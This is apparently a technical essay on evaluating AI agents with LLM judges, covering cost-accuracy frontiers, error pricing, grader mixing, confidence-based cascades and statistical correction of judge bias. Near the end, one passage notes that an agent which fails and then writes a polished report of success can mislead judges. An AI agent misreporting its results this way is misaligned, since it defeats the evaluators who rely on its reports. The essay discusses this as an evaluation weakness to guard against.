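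Ten settings are on the step-level frontier and eight are on the task-level frontier, but only six are on both. Luna at low effort is an example of why the two differ. It has the lowest step-level score of all 18 settings because it judges feasibility and progress poorly. But the task-level score depends only on completed subgoals, which Luna identifies better at low effort than at medium effort, so the low-effort setting is on the task-level frontier at a cost of $9.66.

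Wang and colleagues chose Sol at maximum effort to grade agents on the benchmark. That setting is on neither of these two frontiers, because Sol at extra high effort has the same published scores and costs $30 less. Sol at maximum effort is on the subgoal-level frontier, which is probably the relevant one, since the benchmark counts a run as successful only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal. But it scores only 0.2 points higher there than Terra at maximum effort, a difference of about six of the 2,814 verdicts, and costs $95 more.

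### What size and reasoning effort bought

At maximum effort, going from Luna to Terra raised the step-level score from 75.7 to 80.9 at ten times the cost. Going from Terra to Sol raised it only to 82.0, at 1.6 times Terra's cost.

Improving results through more reasoning cost much less on the small model, Luna. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 4.7 points for $5.92 on Luna, 3.7 points for $59.68 on Terra and 7.2 points for $60.61 on Sol. The input was the same in all 18 settings, averaging 144,566 tokens per run, and made up most of the cost. So although Luna wrote nine times as much at maximum effort as it did without reasoning, its total cost rose by only 62%.

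Adding a little reasoning could lower a model's score. Terra scored 77.2 without reasoning, slightly more than at low, medium or high effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small reasoning allowance may cut the model's thinking short.

The best judges come close to people on some questions but not on others. Sol at maximum effort scored 94.3 on whether a step completed its subgoal, compared with 97.6 for humans. It scored 61.9 on feasibility, where humans scored 91.6, and 74.7 on progress, where humans scored 94.1. Feasibility can be hard to judge because a menu option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. People also agreed less about feasibility (kappa of 0.85) than about which subgoal a step targets (0.99).

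Reasoning made this weakness worse. Annotators labelled 15.3% of the steps infeasible. Sol labelled 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, while its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9. For someone who wants to know whether agents recognise impossible tasks, Sol without reasoning dominates every other Sol setting, even though it has the lowest subgoal-level score in the table. Terra at medium effort scores almost as well on feasibility (67.4) and costs about half as much.

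The human scores compare an annotator's labels with those a reviewer gave before seeing the annotator's. These scores may be slightly too high, because annotators could revise their labels after the reviewer's feedback, but this effect is too small to explain the gap on feasibility and progress.

The judge's errors also affect the benchmark's scores for agents. The average run has 9.2 subgoals, so if Sol is right on 94.1% of subgoals and its errors are independent, 43% of runs (1 − 0.941^9.2) have at least one wrong verdict. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult runs, and not every wrong verdict changes whether the run counts as a success. But the gaps between agents are small. On the agent frontier, the Luna agent succeeded on 74.4% of tasks at $0.51 each and Claude Opus 4.8 on 77.7% at $5.60, and grading errors could account for much of that 3.3-point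 difference.

Grading a run with this judge costs about $0.82, more than running the Luna agent. A frontier that includes only the agent's fees leaves out most of the cost of evaluating Luna.

### When graders are comparable

A frontier is meaningful only if every grader has graded the same items. In PaperBench, o3-mini graded code repositories, while GPT-OSS-120B graded short olympiad proofs with a reference solution. Putting the two sets of judges on one plot would make GPT-OSS-120B appear to dominate o3-mini, even though their tasks were different.

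OSWorld-Pro's judges all graded the same runs, but the step-level score can compare them on different questions. Wang and colleagues score feasibility only on steps where the judge identified the right subgoal, progress only where it was also right about feasibility, and completion only where it was also right about progress. A judge that misidentifies the subgoal on a confusing step is therefore not scored on the later questions about that step. The subgoal-level and task-level scores don't have this problem.

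Every grader on the frontier also has to be scored against the same reference labels. The Universal Verifier, for example, scored much higher against labels that annotators had revised after reading its reasoning. Scoring it against the revised labels and a rival against the original ones could rank the two in the wrong order.

Costs need a common unit, such as dollars per run, with prices taken from the same date and caching treated the same way. Wang and colleagues multiplied token counts by list prices for all 18 settings, so the costs of the settings can be compared with one another but may not match a real bill.

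The frontier also depends on which graders were tested. Wang and colleagues' judge receives the whole run in one request, which can contain hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data. Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of that size, so Claude, Gemini and open-weight models are missing from the comparison. The team also ran its early prompt experiments with Luna at medium effort, and a prompt designed around another model might have produced a different frontier.

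If these conditions hold, a frontier is useful to readers with different needs. A team that grades millions of training runs may want Luna at $0.05 a run, while one that grades a few hundred runs for a published comparison can afford Sol.

### Gaps within the noise

Every grader on a frontier scores higher than the next cheaper one, but the difference may be too small to trust. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, the step-level score differed by up to 0.6 points across three runs of the same judge. They then ran each of the 18 settings only once. If a setting has to beat the last one kept by more than 0.6 points, the step-level frontier shrinks from ten settings to eight. The same margin cuts the task-level frontier from eight settings to four, removing every Sol setting and leaving Luna with no reasoning and with low effort, and Terra with no reasoning and with maximum effort.

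The noise at the subgoal and task levels may be greater than 0.6 points. As Luna's reasoning effort rises, its subgoal-level score goes from 84.3 to 88.5, then to 85.1, 84.0, 87.3 and 91.2. Random variation between single runs seems at least as likely to explain these swings as a real effect of effort. Repeating the Luna settings a few times would settle this for about $10 to $15 each.

Repeated grading reveals only how much the judge's own verdicts vary. The scores would also change with a different sample of agent runs. For the subgoal-level score, the usual 95% margin is

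1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of subgoals. For Luna at maximum effort this gives 1.96 × √(0.912 × 0.088 / 2,814) = 0.0105, so its accuracy is 91.2% plus or minus about one point. The formula treats the subgoals as independent, but those in one run share the same screenshots and the same agent. If errors within a run have a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows to about 1.7 points.

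Checking whether these margins overlap is not a sound way to compare the judges, because they all graded the same runs and a hard sample would lower all their scores together. It is better to resample the runs. The researcher draws 305 runs at random with replacement, recalculates every judge's score on that sample, finds the frontier, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The share of samples in which a judge reaches the frontier shows how secure its place is. Publishing that share next to each judge would be more informative than a line through 18 points. Resampling adds no model fees, since it reuses existing verdicts.

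Agent frontiers have the same problem, and repeated runs are more expensive for agents. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used single runs for most results because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model.

### Changing prices and set-up costs

A frontier in dollars becomes outdated when prices change. Before Luna's price cut in July 2026, grading the OSWorld-Pro set at maximum effort would have cost about $77 instead of $15.45. Luna would still have been cheaper than Terra at Terra's current price, so it would have stayed on the frontier, but the case for choosing it would have been much weaker. Kapoor and colleagues give a similar example from the leaderboard, o3, whose price fell by 80% after its release.

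The 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues recommends publishing input and output token counts with the costs, so that readers can recalculate the frontier at current prices. Wang and colleagues published these counts, so readers can check their assumptions. They priced every request at the rate for short inputs. A run uses about 2,600 input tokens per step, so runs of more than about 100 steps would exceed the 272,000-token limit above which OpenAI doubles Luna's input price. The longest run had 149 steps. Real bills could be somewhat higher, unless caching offsets the difference.

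However, token counts are not a good substitute for dollars. Sorting the OSWorld-Pro judges by output tokens gives a step-level frontier of six settings, four of which are Sol, while five of the ten settings on the dollar frontier are Luna. Sol uses fewer tokens to reach a given score, but each of its output tokens costs about 17 times as much as Luna's. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 likewise reached the token frontier on three of eight benchmarks but the cost frontier on only one.

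Frontiers usually show the cost of one more grade and leave out the cost of setting up the grader. Kapoor and colleagues separated the two for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They spent about $2.70 on a search for shorter prompts, which cut the cost of running the GPT-3.5 version by 53% and recovered the $2.70 after roughly 1,300 questions. Set-up costs for graders can be far higher. A grader like the Universal Verifier, with an estimated $12,000 of design work, may be on the frontier for a large developer and far from it for a small one. A comparison that includes set-up costs should therefore state the number of runs it assumes or show a separate frontier for each of several volumes.

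### Choosing by the price of an error

A frontier doesn't identify the best grader for a particular user. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose doing this with a price per error, the amount the user would pay to avoid one mistake. They apply it to models that answer questions, but it works for graders too:

total cost = grading cost + price per error × number of errors

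The user chooses the grader with the lowest total cost, including the cost of wrong verdicts. On OSWorld-Pro, Luna at maximum effort misgrades about 248 of the 2,814 subgoals and Terra about 172. Terra costs $139.59 more and avoids 76 errors, so it is the better choice if a wrong verdict costs more than 139.59 / 76 = $1.84. The same calculation for the other settings gives the following.

| Price of one wrong verdict | Best setting | Grading cost | Wrong verdicts |
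|---|---|---|---|
| Under $0.001 | Luna, none | $9.53 | 442 |
| $0.001 to $0.08 | Luna, low | $9.66 | 324 |
| $0.08 to $1.84 | Luna, maximum | $15.45 | 248 |
| $1.84 to $16.80 | Terra, maximum | $155.04 | 172 |
| Over $16.80 | Sol, maximum | $249.60 | 166 |

At $5 per error, for example, the total is $1,013 for Terra, $1,080 for Sol and $1,254 for Luna at maximum effort. The threshold of $16.80 is very uncertain because it depends on Sol's lead of six verdicts over Terra.

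The same calculation applies to human graders. The 5,000 hours of labelling included work by both annotators and reviewers, so a single pass might take half as long and cost $50,000 at $20 an hour. If it matched the human subgoal-level score of 95.6%, it would avoid about 42 of Sol's errors, which would be worthwhile only if each error cost at least about $1,200. Marking completed subgoals without labelling every step would be faster and would lower that threshold.

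The hard part is estimating the price of an error. Zellinger and Thomson price an error in medical diagnosis at $333 by multiplying the average malpractice payout by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This leaves out the harm to the patient. For a grader, the equivalent is the chance that a wrong verdict changes a decision, multiplied by the cost of the wrong decision. If someone later finds and corrects the wrong verdict, the price is at least the cost of that person's time. At $20 an hour, $1.84 pays for five and a half minutes of their time.

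A precise estimate is often unnecessary, since the same grader is best over a wide range of prices. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because its fees are small compared with the cost of errors. This is good advice when each verdict is used individually, such as to decide whether an agent is safe to release. It is less convincing when thousands of verdicts are averaged, because one more error may cost almost nothing.

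Using a single price for errors also assumes that they are all equally bad. If false positives and false negatives are not equally bad, the user needs a separate price for each. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the Qwen judge was slightly more accurate than the Claude judge, with eight more false positives but nine fewer false negatives. Ignoring fees, Claude is the better choice when a false positive costs more than 9/8 as much as a false negative. A frontier based on accuracy could therefore exclude the judge that many users should prefer.

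### Choosing by a minimum accuracy

Some users need a fixed level of accuracy, for instance because a contract or release policy sets one. Extra accuracy has no value to them, so the only relevant point on the frontier is the cheapest grader that meets the requirement.

Suppose a developer needs at least 91% accuracy on OSWorld-Pro's subgoals. Luna at maximum effort scores 91.2% and costs $15.45, but with the one-point margin calculated above, its true accuracy could be as low as 90.2%. The cheapest setting whose lower bound is at least 91% is Terra at high effort, which scores 92.2% and costs $103.44. The developer could pay for Terra on every batch of runs, or pay once for more human labels to find out whether Luna is accurate enough. For a large volume of runs, the labels could be the better investment.

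A developer who tries many settings on the same labelled runs should test the chosen one on new runs, because with 18 settings, one that is slightly below the requirement may pass by luck.

### Mixing two graders

A developer can also create a grader between two points on the frontier by assigning runs to them at random. If a share q of the runs goes to grader B and the rest to grader A, then

cost = (1 − q) × cost of A + q × cost of B

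expected accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy of A + q × accuracy of B

Splitting runs between two graders in different proportions can produce any point on the straight line between them. At the task level, sending about two thirds of the OSWorld-Pro runs to Sol at extra high effort and the rest to Terra at maximum effort would cost $198.52, the same as Sol at medium effort, and have an expected score of 92.8 rather than 92.5. A similar mixture beats Sol at high effort. Both of these Sol settings are on the task-level frontier, but a developer willing to mix graders would have no reason to choose either. The mixtures' advantage is again within the noise, though.

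For this reason, both papers by Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as the convex hull, the outer boundary that remains when mixtures are allowed. The hull contains fewer graders than the ordinary frontier. On the subgoal-level measure, it consists of the five settings in the table of error prices. Three Terra settings (no reasoning, high effort and extra high effort) are on the frontier but not on the hull, so none of them is the best choice at any price per error.

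The leaderboard's hull starts at zero cost and zero accuracy because a user can always decide not to deploy an agent. For a grader, the free option is to give every item the same verdict. Since 65.3% of OSWorld-Pro's subgoals were completed, passing them all would give 65.3% accuracy at zero cost, so a grader's hull should start there.

Random mixing works exactly for measures that are averages over runs, such as accuracy or the task-level score, but only approximately for F1. It suits estimates of an agent's success rate better than decisions about individual runs, because some runs still get the less accurate grader. Every agent's runs also have to be assigned to graders at random. If one agent's runs mostly went to the more lenient grader, its measured success rate would rise even if it performed no better. A cascade, which uses the cheap grader's confidence to decide which runs need the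 expensive one, is worth using only if it does better than random assignment at the same cost.

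## Cheap grader first, expensive grader when unsure

A cascade sends a run to the expensive grader only when the cheap one is unsure. In tests on written answers, cascades have often cut grading costs by half or more with little loss of accuracy. They work only if the cheap grader is less confident on the items it gets wrong and the expensive grader gets those items right. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a cascade on complete agent trajectories.

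### The rule and its arithmetic

A cascade of two graders has three steps:

1. The cheap grader gives a verdict and a confidence value.
2. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise the expensive grader judges the run, and its verdict replaces the first one.

The confidence value can be the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, or the share of repeated gradings that agree. The cost and accuracy of the cascade are

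expected cost per run = c₁ + e × c₂

accuracy = (1 − e) × a₁ + e × a₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs per grade of the cheap and expensive graders, and e is the share of runs escalated to the expensive grader. The cheap grader has accuracy a₁ on the runs it keeps, and the expensive grader has accuracy a₂ on the escalated runs. These usually differ from the graders' overall accuracies because the escalated runs tend to be harder.

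Suppose a cheap judge costs $0.05 a run and grades 85% of 1,000 runs correctly, while an expensive one costs $0.80 a run and grades 93% correctly. The prices are close to those of GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol on OSWorld-Pro, but the accuracies are invented. The cascade sends the expensive judge the 300 runs on which the cheap judge is least confident. If the cheap judge's confidence tracks its accuracy, most of its 150 errors, say 115, are among those 300 runs. If not, the 300 runs are effectively a random sample and contain about 45 of the errors.

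| | Informative confidence | Uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge's accuracy on 700 accepted runs | 95% | 85% |
| Expensive judge's accuracy on 300 escalated runs | 85% | 93% |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 92.0% | 87.4% |
| Cost per run | $0.29 | $0.29 |

When the cheap judge's confidence is informative, the cascade is one point less accurate than the expensive judge at 36% of the price. When it is uninformative, the cascade does no better than splitting runs at random, which would also reach 87.4% and would cost slightly less ($0.275) because runs sent to the expensive judge would skip the cheap one. A fair test of a cascade therefore includes a random-escalation control that sends the same share of items to the expensive judge or spends the same amount.

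### Setting the threshold

A grader is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If the cheap judge is calibrated, a developer can calculate the escalation threshold from the cost of an error. If a wrong verdict costs $5 and the expensive judge costs $0.80 per run, escalating saves money on average when the expensive judge's accuracy on the escalated runs exceeds the cheap judge's confidence by more than 16 percentage points (0.80 / 5 = 0.16).

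A cascade needs a judge whose confidence ranks correct verdicts above errors, even if that confidence is badly calibrated. A judge that reports 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 97% separates its errors perfectly. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

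In practice, developers choose the threshold on labelled items that both judges have graded. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared two ways of doing this. For each candidate threshold, they scored every item as −1 if only the expensive judge was right, 1 if only the cascade was right, and 0 otherwise. The simpler rule takes the cheapest threshold whose average score is at least −0.02, a loss of two points. The stricter one requires

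average − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of items. On 100 labelled pairs, one threshold lost exactly two points and passed the simple rule. With two losses and no gains, s is 0.141, so the lower bound is −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.141 / 10 = −0.043, and the strict rule rejects it. With 100 labels, even one loss without a gain to offset it is enough for rejection.

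The lower-bound rule's strictness seems worthwhile. In 2,000 simulated draws, the simple rule selected a cascade that lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time, regardless of the number of labels. With 96 labels, the lower-bound rule did so about 5% of the time, and 0.6% with a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks.

Either rule can go wrong when the labelled items are a different mix from the items being graded. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, chose thresholds on 30% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. In one dataset, the 78 items used to choose the thresholds happened to be easier than the others. With a small model as the first judge, the cascade escalated only 16% of the test items and finished 17 points below the expensive judge. With a stronger first judge, it escalated nothing. Subramanian concludes that a developer needs a few hundred labelled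 items from the material the cascade will grade.

### The guarantee in "Trust or Escalate"

Some users need a limit on how often the accepted verdicts are wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, designed a cascade that provides one. The user chooses α, the tolerated rate of disagreement with the human majority, and δ, the tolerated chance that the procedure fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected threshold λ then satisfies

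P(verdict matches the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and counts the disagreements among the verdicts that threshold accepts on a labelled calibration set. It uses that count and the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. If the bound is no higher than α, the procedure tries a looser threshold. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed.

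When n accepted verdicts contain no disagreement, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). If α and δ are both 0.10, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted verdicts to pass, since 1 − 0.1^(1/22) = 0.099.

For a cascade, the procedure calibrates each judge on the items that earlier judges left undecided, and divides δ by the number of judges. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays below α if every judge's rate does. With three judges, each needs at least 33 accepted verdicts instead of 22. An item gets no verdict if the last judge is also unsure.

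The guarantee holds only if the calibration items are a random sample from the same population as the items to be graded. It is also an average over all accepted verdicts, which can hide the errors that matter. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its runs, a judge that marks every run as a failure would be right about 95% of them and so meet a 90% target. A developer selecting training data should apply the test only to accepted pass verdicts.

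Jung and colleagues tested the method on preferences between chatbot answers, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as successive judges. These models are now old, but the results are still instructive. The cascade met its target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% set by δ = 0.10. It gave a verdict on only 63.2% of the pairs. Accepting every verdict to which GPT-4 gave a stated probability above 0.85 met the target in only 0.1% of splits, because GPT-4 was overconfident.

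To get better confidence values, Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as a single GPT-4 call per pair. With one prompt instead of five, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as GPT-4 and still judged 60.9% of pairs.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for a judge that sends uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation. Error rates stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

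The guarantee held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on another, though coverage fell to 55.4%. Larger differences between the calibration and test data can break it. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested certified thresholds on classification tasks that differed from the calibration data, for example in topic or in the available options. With a 10% limit on errors and δ = 0.10, a valid guarantee would fail on average in at most about three of 27 tests. The best method exceeded the limit in three to five, and one that relied on the model's highest probability did so in five to 15. An agent developer who calibrates on last year's agents takes the same kind of risk.

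### Tests in 2026

Most of the recent tests use decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The best known is Jev, a hosted service from TypeSafe. In a timing test by Li and colleagues, 1,000 judgements cost $0.044 with Jev and $12.18 with GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

The table shows their results with GPT-6 as the second judge and Subramanian's with Claude Opus 5.5. RewardBench contains pairs of chatbot answers with a known preference, while JudgeBench and PPE contain pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. LLMBar tests instruction following. The researchers fixed all thresholds before the test.

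| First and second judge | Test items | Escalated | Cascade accuracy | Second judge alone | Share of second judge's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, GPT-6 | 1,340 RewardBench pairs | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| Jev, GPT-6 | 270 JudgeBench pairs | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Jev, GPT-6 (live) | 400 PPE pairs | 68% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| Jev, GPT-6 (live) | 170 new JudgeBench pairs | 89% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |
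| Jev, Opus 5.5 | LLMBar | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 15% |
| Perplexity's Decider, Opus 5.5 | LLMBar | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 21% |
| Jev, Opus 5.5 | JudgeBench | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% | – |

Jev alone was about as accurate as GPT-6 on RewardBench (92.8% against 92.4%), and the cascade cut costs there by almost three quarters. On the new JudgeBench pairs, Jev scored only 70.9%, so the cascade escalated nearly everything and cut costs by 9%.

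Across the 1,610 pairs in the first two rows, the cascade escalated 31.5% of pairs but cost 41.4% as much as GPT-6 alone, because JudgeBench pairs are more expensive to judge and the cascade escalates more of them. An estimate of savings should therefore use the price of the escalated items for c₂.

Li and colleagues also ran a random-escalation control on a larger pool of 4,850 items. The cascade scored 90.2%, random escalation at the same cost scored 89.0%, and GPT-6 alone scored 90.0%. Escalating by confidence instead of at random therefore added 1.2 points. Choosing a better second judge mattered about as much as having a cascade. GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 91.1% on this pool for half of GPT-6's price, and a cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 scored 91.2% for 17% of GPT-6's price.

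*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses a harder test, comparing each cascade with the best single judge, including the cascade's own first judge. It covers 5,003 judgements on single criteria, in nine sets that include chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies and learners' essays. With Jev first and a small LLM judge second, the cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets. It cost 6.6% as much as that judge on the chemistry answers but 99.8% as much on the essays, where Jev's confidence was unrelated to whether its judgements were correct.

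The gains in accuracy were small. With thresholds chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the largest improvement over the best single judge was 1.5 points, and the cascades were less accurate than that judge on six of the nine sets. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found no gain above 2.7 points with small LLM judges in any condition, even with thresholds chosen on the test items, which inflates the cascade's measured accuracy.

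*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tests a cascade whose first judge is poor. That judge, CLM, is an open decision model with 8 billion parameters. It was right on 54.9% of RewardBench pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A correction fitted on held-out items made its confidence well calibrated, to within about six points on average. The cascade had to retain 97% of the accuracy of the second judge, Qwen3-32B, on the calibration items.

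| Test items | Escalated | Cascade | Random escalation | Second judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.3% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 86.8% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 92.3% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 82.7% |
| RM-Bench | 95.4% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.0% |
| JudgeBench | 97.9% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 61.5% |

On two further sets the cascade escalated every item. CLM's confidence was well calibrated, but a cascade can accept almost no verdicts when that confidence is only 55%. Nandakishore did not compare the cascade's cost with the second judge's, but escalating more than 92% of items saves less than 8% of the calls to that judge.

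### Shared errors set the ceiling

An escalated item gets the second judge's verdict, so the two judges' disagreements on accepted items determine whether the cascade beats the second judge:

cascade accuracy − second judge's accuracy = share accepted where only the first is right − share accepted where only the second is right

No threshold can correct the pairs that both judges get wrong. On the full set of 350 JudgeBench pairs, Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. Both were wrong on 15 pairs, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would reach 335 / 350 = 95.7% accuracy. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share only about five.

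If two judges have the same error rate w and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of items that both get wrong is w² + ρ × w × (1 − w). Suppose each is wrong on 15% of runs and ρ is 0.4, about the correlation Kohli measured in panels. Both are then wrong on 7.35% of runs, so a cascade of the two can be at most 92.65% accurate. If their errors were independent, the limit would be 97.75%.

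Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derived a more general formula for M models that solve problems independently:

undetectable error = s^M × P(all M models are wrong)

where s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. Liu measured this floor at zero on a set of competition mathematics problems, 3.0% on graduate science questions and 14.3% on a broad multiple-choice test. A pass-or-fail verdict has only one wrong answer, so s is 1, the worst case.

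Confident errors are the most damaging, because the cascade accepts them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded levels with three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of verdicts, whereas 50.3% would be expected if their errors were independent. Larger models from the same developers repeated it in 94.8%. Some of the 84 errors may be faults in the labels, since human raters had disagreed about most of the items with several ratings. Still, paying for a larger second judge would have corrected very few of them.

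### A person as the second grader

When the second grader is a person, c₂ is so large that the first judge's price matters less than the share of runs it escalates. Suppose the first judge costs $0.80 a run and a person costs $38, as for a TRAIL trace at $20 an hour. Escalating 10% of runs costs 0.80 + 0.10 × 38 = $4.60 a run. Halving the judge's price would save $0.40, while reducing the escalated share from 10% to 8% would save $0.76. It therefore makes sense to start with the most accurate automated judge available, or with a short cascade of automated judges.

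People also find the escalated items harder. In the study by Jung and colleagues, an average of 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs that the cascade judged, compared with 81.5% on pairs it left undecided. The value of a₂ should therefore be based on human accuracy on escalated items.

One human reviewer may not be enough for the cases where the cheap grader is unsure. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, two people reviewed the same 157 runs and agreed on 73.9% of the checks, while the automated judge and a reviewer agreed on 81.8%. After discussion, the two reviewers agreed on every check in 150 of the runs. Adding a second reviewer and a discussion would more than double the cost of human review.

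In the same data, the reviewers failed eight of the 73 runs that the judge had passed, but passed none of the runs it had failed. Reviewing only the runs the judge passed would have found every wrong verdict on a whole run with about half the work. When a judge's errors are mostly in one direction, its verdict may be a better guide to which runs to escalate than its confidence.

These designs still need testing. Li and colleagues left a final human review to future work, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) describes the review of undecided items as an open problem. The human grades from a cascade also can't be used to estimate an agent's success rate. That estimate requires a random sample, and people grade only the runs on which the judge was unsure.

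### Long agent runs

Subramanian ran the closest test on trajectories, using decision models to grade 292 web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench, but did not build a cascade from them. Perplexity's Decider separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.895 for Jev and 0.933 for Opus 5.5. This is encouraging for a cheap first stage. However, the judges received only text, with no screenshots and the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters a step, and AUROC doesn't measure whether a model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

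AURA-Eval gives some indirect evidence that agreement between judges can serve as confidence, since its unanimous verdicts were almost always right. But a cascade that accepted only those verdicts would have meant paying for five judges on every trajectory and still escalating 65% of them.

Cascades are harder to run well on long inputs. Small judges lose accuracy on them. On pairs of answers about documents of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, Jev scored 70.8%, while GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 81.3%. Some decision models reject inputs above 32,000 tokens, and an average OSWorld-Pro run has about 145,000. The price gap is also smaller among judges that can read a whole run. Sol costs about 16 times as much as Luna on OSWorld-Pro, whereas GPT-6 costs 277 times as much as Jev on short texts.

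A long run also requires many verdicts. Suppose a judge is confident about 90% of subgoals, independently of one another. With 9.2 subgoals per run, it is confident about all of them in 0.9^9.2 = 38% of runs, and the cascade escalates the other 62%. In practice the uncertain verdicts probably cluster in difficult runs, which would lower the escalated share. Wang and colleagues point out that desktop runs are path-dependent, so a judge has to follow each subgoal through the steps before it. Escalating only the uncertain subgoals would therefore save little, because the second judge would still have to read most of the run and input makes up most of the cost.

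The same clustering affects the threshold, because subgoals from one run are not independent observations. A guarantee like that of Jung and colleagues must therefore be based on the number of runs rather than subgoals, so the minimum of 22 accepted verdicts becomes 22 accepted runs.

Misleading evidence may be the most serious problem. Li and colleagues found that Jev's confidence was worse at identifying its errors when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one, with an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.84. An agent that fails and then writes a polished report of success can mislead a judge in a similar way, and the judges in OSReward all tended to believe such reports. A second judge that reads the same report may make the same mistake. One that inspects the files or the database, as VeriCUA does, is more likely to correct it, but only if the first judge is unsure enough to escalate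 the run.

A first experiment would be fairly cheap. Grading the 305 OSWorld-Pro runs three times with Luna at maximum effort would cost about $46, and agreement among the three grades could serve as the confidence value. Grading every run once with Sol would add $250 and make it possible to measure how the cascade performs at any threshold, compared with escalating runs at random.

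## Correcting automated scores with a sample of human grades

If a judge is too lenient or too strict, its estimate of an agent's success rate will be wrong however many runs it grades. A developer can correct the estimate with human grades for a small sample of runs, using either the judge's error rates or the average difference between the human grades and the judge's. The average difference usually gives a more precise result, but it requires human grades for every agent.

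### Why more runs don't help

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful runs (its sensitivity, or recall) and fails 80% of failed runs (its specificity). If an agent succeeds in 57.1% of its runs, the judge passes 0.9 × 0.571 + 0.2 × 0.429 = 60.0% of them. With 100 runs, the usual 95% interval is 50.4% to 69.6%, which includes the true rate of 57.1%. With 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to 59% to 61% and no longer includes the true rate.

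Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a similar judge grading 1,000 items. The 95% intervals around its raw scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the judge's errors roughly cancelled out.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Let x be the true success rate, p the share of runs the judge passes, s its sensitivity and t its specificity. With these symbols, the first section's formula for the measured rate is

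p = s × x + (1 − t) × (1 − x) = (s + t − 1) × x + (1 − t)

Solving for x gives

x = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the judge above, x = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 57.1%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges.

The denominator, s + t − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes failures as often as successes. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the observed rate. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.4 points when the index is 0.7 and 10 points when it is 0.1. When the index is 0, the judge passes the same share of runs however good the agent is, so the true rate can't be recovered from its score. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge above passed only 15% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate would be −7%.

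Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from a calibration sample that both people and the judge have graded. If the sample contains m₁ successes and m₀ failures, and the judge alone grades n other runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + x² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

More judge grades reduce only the p(1 − p)/n term. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the human sample.

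### A worked example

Suppose an agent completes 1,100 runs and people grade 100 of them, chosen at random. The judge passes 600 of the other 1,000. The verdicts on the human-graded runs are as follows.

| | Human: success | Human: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Judge: fail | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

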